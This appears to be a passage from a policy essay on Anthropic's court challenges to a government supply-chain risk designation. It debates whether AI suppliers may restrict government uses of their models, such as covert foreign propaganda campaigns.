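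Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

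The dispute did not concern influence operations. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, announced limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but not on influence operations. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any restriction a company builds into a model. If the ability to change a model's behaviour is itself a risk, a supplier that trains its model to refuse covert propaganda could face the same argument. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company may decide not to risk a similar dispute over foreign propaganda.

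### Should a supplier limit an elected government?

Those who think AI companies should not block lawful campaigns approved by the proper officials argue from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company, and a company that blocks such a campaign is putting its own foreign policy in place of the country's. These opponents also argue that a commander can't plan around software that might refuse in the middle of an operation or that the supplier might change without warning. And one company's refusal may achieve little if a less careful company takes the contract.

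But a government's right to act doesn't oblige any particular company to help. A supplier can refuse, as a print shop can turn down leaflets, and the government can look for another. Suppliers also know their products' weaknesses better than most buyers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said during the dispute that the law had not kept up with AI. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life. Propaganda law has a similar problem, since Congress wrote its ban on domestic propaganda long before software could be used to argue with thousands of people at once.

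The argument from elections is weaker for covert influence abroad than for most military work. Voters can't judge a campaign they don't know about, and the Filipinos who read the posts about China's vaccine had no vote in American elections. Congress could provide some accountability, but it currently learns of a campaign only after it has begun. Secrecy also weakens the companies' case, because a supplier that can't see a classified campaign can't judge it well.

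Limits agreed in the contract are easier to defend than surprises in the model's behaviour. A company could refuse to support disinformation aimed at civilians, say so before signing, and promise not to change the model during an operation without notice. The government could then accept the terms or buy from someone else. That would answer the complaint about reliability and most of the complaint about democracy, provided the government did not punish the company for refusing. But the protection of foreign audiences would still depend on the terms a few companies were willing to offer, and a later chief executive could drop those terms. A law against covert disinformation aimed at foreign civilians would last longer and bind every supplier, but Congress has so far written its prohibitions mainly to protect Americans.
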